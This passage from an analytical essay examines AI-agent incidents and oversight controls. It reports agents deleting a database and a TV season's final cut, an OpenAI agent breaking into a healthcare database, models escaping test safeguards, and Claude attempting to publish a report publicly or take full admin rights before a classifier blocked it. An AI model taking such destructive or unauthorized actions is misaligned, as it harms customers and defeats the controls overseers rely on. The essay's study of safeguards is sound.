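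Railway (2026) announced that by May 1, customers could also undo deletions made through the API for 48 hours. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the choice of token clearer. These changes protect every customer, including those who have never heard of the incident.

Railway could have acted sooner. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer asked about a volume that had disappeared on April 13, eleven days before Crane's loss. An employee explained that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. A company that reviewed every such loss might have added the delay in time, whether or not an agent had caused the earlier one.

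### Incidents and policies since September

In October 2026, an AI agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server and was unsupervised. If those reports are accurate, the obvious missing control was a copy of the final cut that the agent couldn't reach.

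Other incidents involved agents at the companies that develop them. *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (O'Flaherty, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian national healthcare database while doing research. The incident, which became public in September, followed the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test's safeguards.

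Those incidents affected how other companies use agents. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that several large and mid-sized banks are changing the rules for agents they built themselves. The measures include:

- separating agents from critical systems
- restricting the credentials that agents receive, and keeping passwords and records out of their reach
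- limiting how long an agent can keep working
- isolating test environments from the systems that run daily banking
- planning how to keep operating if the bank has to shut an agent down

These are institutional controls in a strict sense, since none depends on somebody reading a prompt. Two of them, keeping credentials out of reach and isolating test environments, would have protected PocketOS. The report relies on unnamed sources, and only one of them described the time limits and shutdown plans. It is too early to know whether the measures work. They may also have drawbacks. One source said that the Hugging Face attack had made banks more reluctant to adopt the latest models.

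Banks are unusually cautious, but Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) found that fear of rogue agents was leading other firms to limit agents' autonomy too.

### One setting for everybody

Some companies set their agents' controls centrally before anything goes wrong. Anthropic makes auto mode the default for its own staff's coding agents. Auto mode is the classifier that stopped far more dangerous commands than 1,053 human testers did. Anthropic describes three actions that it blocked.

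In one incident, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, which are small units of running software, and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. In the third, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Each time, Claude then found a safer method or asked the employee what to do.

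The billing example is the most instructive because it resembles the Amazon and PocketOS cases, except that the classifier flagged the excessive permission as it was being created, before anyone could misuse it. But Anthropic chose these three examples and sells the product. It doesn't report how many harmful actions got through at the company, or whether the employees would have refused these three actions themselves.

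A customer's administrator can also make auto mode the default for the whole organization or switch it off, and can add "hard deny" rules for actions that the classifier should never approve, even if a user asks for them. A hard deny rule is weaker than a bank's limit on transfers because it restricts only the agent, and only in auto mode. A user can still leave auto mode or run the forbidden command personally.

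Garner Health, an American healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Its agents connect to its sales, support and data systems. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) draws on interviews with staff at Garner and two other customers. Evan Magnussen, who manages Garner's engineering platform, doesn't credit the classifier alone. He said that letting everyone build their own workflows without telemetry (automatic records of what the agents do) would be "very dangerous".

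Gusto, which sells software to small businesses, routes its agents' connections to outside tools through a checkpoint. The checkpoint limits which tools the agents can use and inspects their prompts before auto mode considers an action. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers block the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete a folder and its contents.

People at all three companies keep some decisions for themselves. A Nuro engineer reads the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Magnussen doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, checks every step by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure, because "you're still responsible for what happens." These are good choices, but they appear to be mostly personal habits. If someone replaced Kunsman and didn't check each step, Gusto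 would lose that control even though its policies hadn't changed.

These are also a vendor's stories about satisfied customers, and their numbers need care. Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included an action that auto mode refused, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". It may be, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. At the classifier's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the chance of at least one in a session with 26 harmless calls is

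1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 10%

Gusto would have to check a sample of the refusals to find out how many had prevented harm. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, but this may be because the most enthusiastic programmers adopted it first.

### What managers report

*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. The research firm Vanson Bourne conducted the survey, which was published in November 2026. The sponsor appears to be Avanade, a technology consultancy whose chief executive presented the findings. Avanade sells advice on AI, so it benefits if companies worry about their controls.

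| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Their chatbots and virtual agents can act without routine review or human approval | 59% |
| Their organization needs a better way to approve, monitor and control AI | 87% |
| AI projects need faster authorization | 87% |
| People in the organization use AI output without checking it | 45% |
| AI has confused who owns a decision | 37% |
| Strong governance, access controls and responsible use are among the highest priorities | 45% |
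| Deploying AI as fast as possible is among the highest priorities | 26% |

Of those who wanted faster authorization, 91% also wanted more effective controls; people who wanted both made up about 79% of everyone surveyed. These goals conflict if a person must approve each project or action, because quicker approvals are usually less careful, but they conflict much less if the organization agrees on standard limits in advance. A manager whose agent stays within those limits could start at once, and reviewers would have more time for agents that would exceed them.

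Among companies that had deployed AI quickly, 46% reported security, privacy or compliance problems, and 25% had lost track of what their AI was doing or what permissions their agents had. Pogorelec gives no matching figures for companies that moved slowly, so it isn't clear that speed was the cause. Among companies with revenue above $5 billion, 70% wanted better controls, compared with 90% of smaller companies. The larger companies may have better controls, or their managers may know less about what their teams do.

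The survey measures opinions, and its questions cover forecasting software and simple automation as well as agents. The managers were describing their own teams, and some may not know which of their systems still need approval to act. The survey is good evidence that managers are dissatisfied with their controls, but it doesn't reliably show how often agents cause harm.

In a survey of 1,100 software developers that TechTarget cites, 96% said they didn't trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before submitting it. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells software that checks code. Still, the gap is a reason not to rely on distrust alone to make people careful.

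### Causes that recur

| Incident | Access wider than the task needed? | What would have prevented or limited the harm | Could a careful person have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer | Yes, on Amazon's account | A role without the power to delete the environment | Probably, by supervising Kiro's changes |
| Amazon's website | Unclear | A limit on how far one change can spread | Probably, by checking the advice |
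| Meta | Yes, the agent could post unasked | A second approval for changes to data access | Yes, as Meta argues |
| PocketOS | Yes | A narrower token, or a delay before deletion | Only beforehand, through the choice and storage of the token |
| Swedish TV season | Apparently | A copy beyond the agent's reach | Unclear |

Excessive access is the most common cause of these incidents. It was present at PocketOS, in the Cost Explorer outage (according to Amazon), and probably in the Swedish case. Inherited permissions make it easy to give an agent too much power, and they are not limited to one company or product.

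Nearly as often, companies had nothing in place to contain a mistake. PocketOS's trouble came from a command that took effect at once, and Amazon admits that a single error on its website spread too far. Delaying such commands by 48 hours doesn't prevent an agent from choosing the wrong action, but it can make the mistake much less harmful.

Two of the five cases strongly support individual oversight. At Meta and on Amazon's website, the agent's mistake was bad advice, and a person had time to check it before acting. An employee who tested the advice would probably have prevented the problem with less effort than any new approval process would require. The Cost Explorer case offers weaker support because it isn't clear what the engineer saw before Kiro made its changes.

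At PocketOS, Crane could have prevented the deletion only by creating a token with narrower permissions or keeping the token off the machine. Paying closer attention during those nine seconds would not have helped. A large company would give such decisions about permissions to an access manager. In a business as small as PocketOS, the founder may have to be the reviewer, the access manager and the person who answers to customers, so whether oversight is individual or institutional matters less than whether somebody has set the limits in advance.

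These cases also show organizations failing. Amazon gave an engineer the wrong role despite its long experience running critical systems. Railway had documented its API's dangerous behavior but hadn't fixed it. Someone who distrusts institutional oversight could fairly argue that companies that overlook such basic controls won't do much better with elaborate ones. The reply is that the missing controls were mostly simple and inexpensive, and that Railway's, at least, will keep working when staff are busy.

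The evidence can't show how much institutional controls reduce accidents. Like the public reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, these incidents overrepresent dramatic failures. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker, so the problem is wider than a handful of stories. But Cyera sells security products, and a list of failures doesn't show how many agents ran safely. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That may be true, but Amazon hasn't published the figures needed to check it.

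Nobody has compared similar companies with and without these controls, and doing so would be difficult because serious accidents may be rare. If one company in 1,000 had a serious accident with an agent each year, and better controls halved that rate, a researcher would need about 47,000 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If near misses were ten times as common, a study that counted them instead would need about 4,700 in each group. Vendors are best placed to run such a study. Railway, for example, could count how many customers have used the 48-hour window to undo a deletion, and how many of those deletions an agent made.
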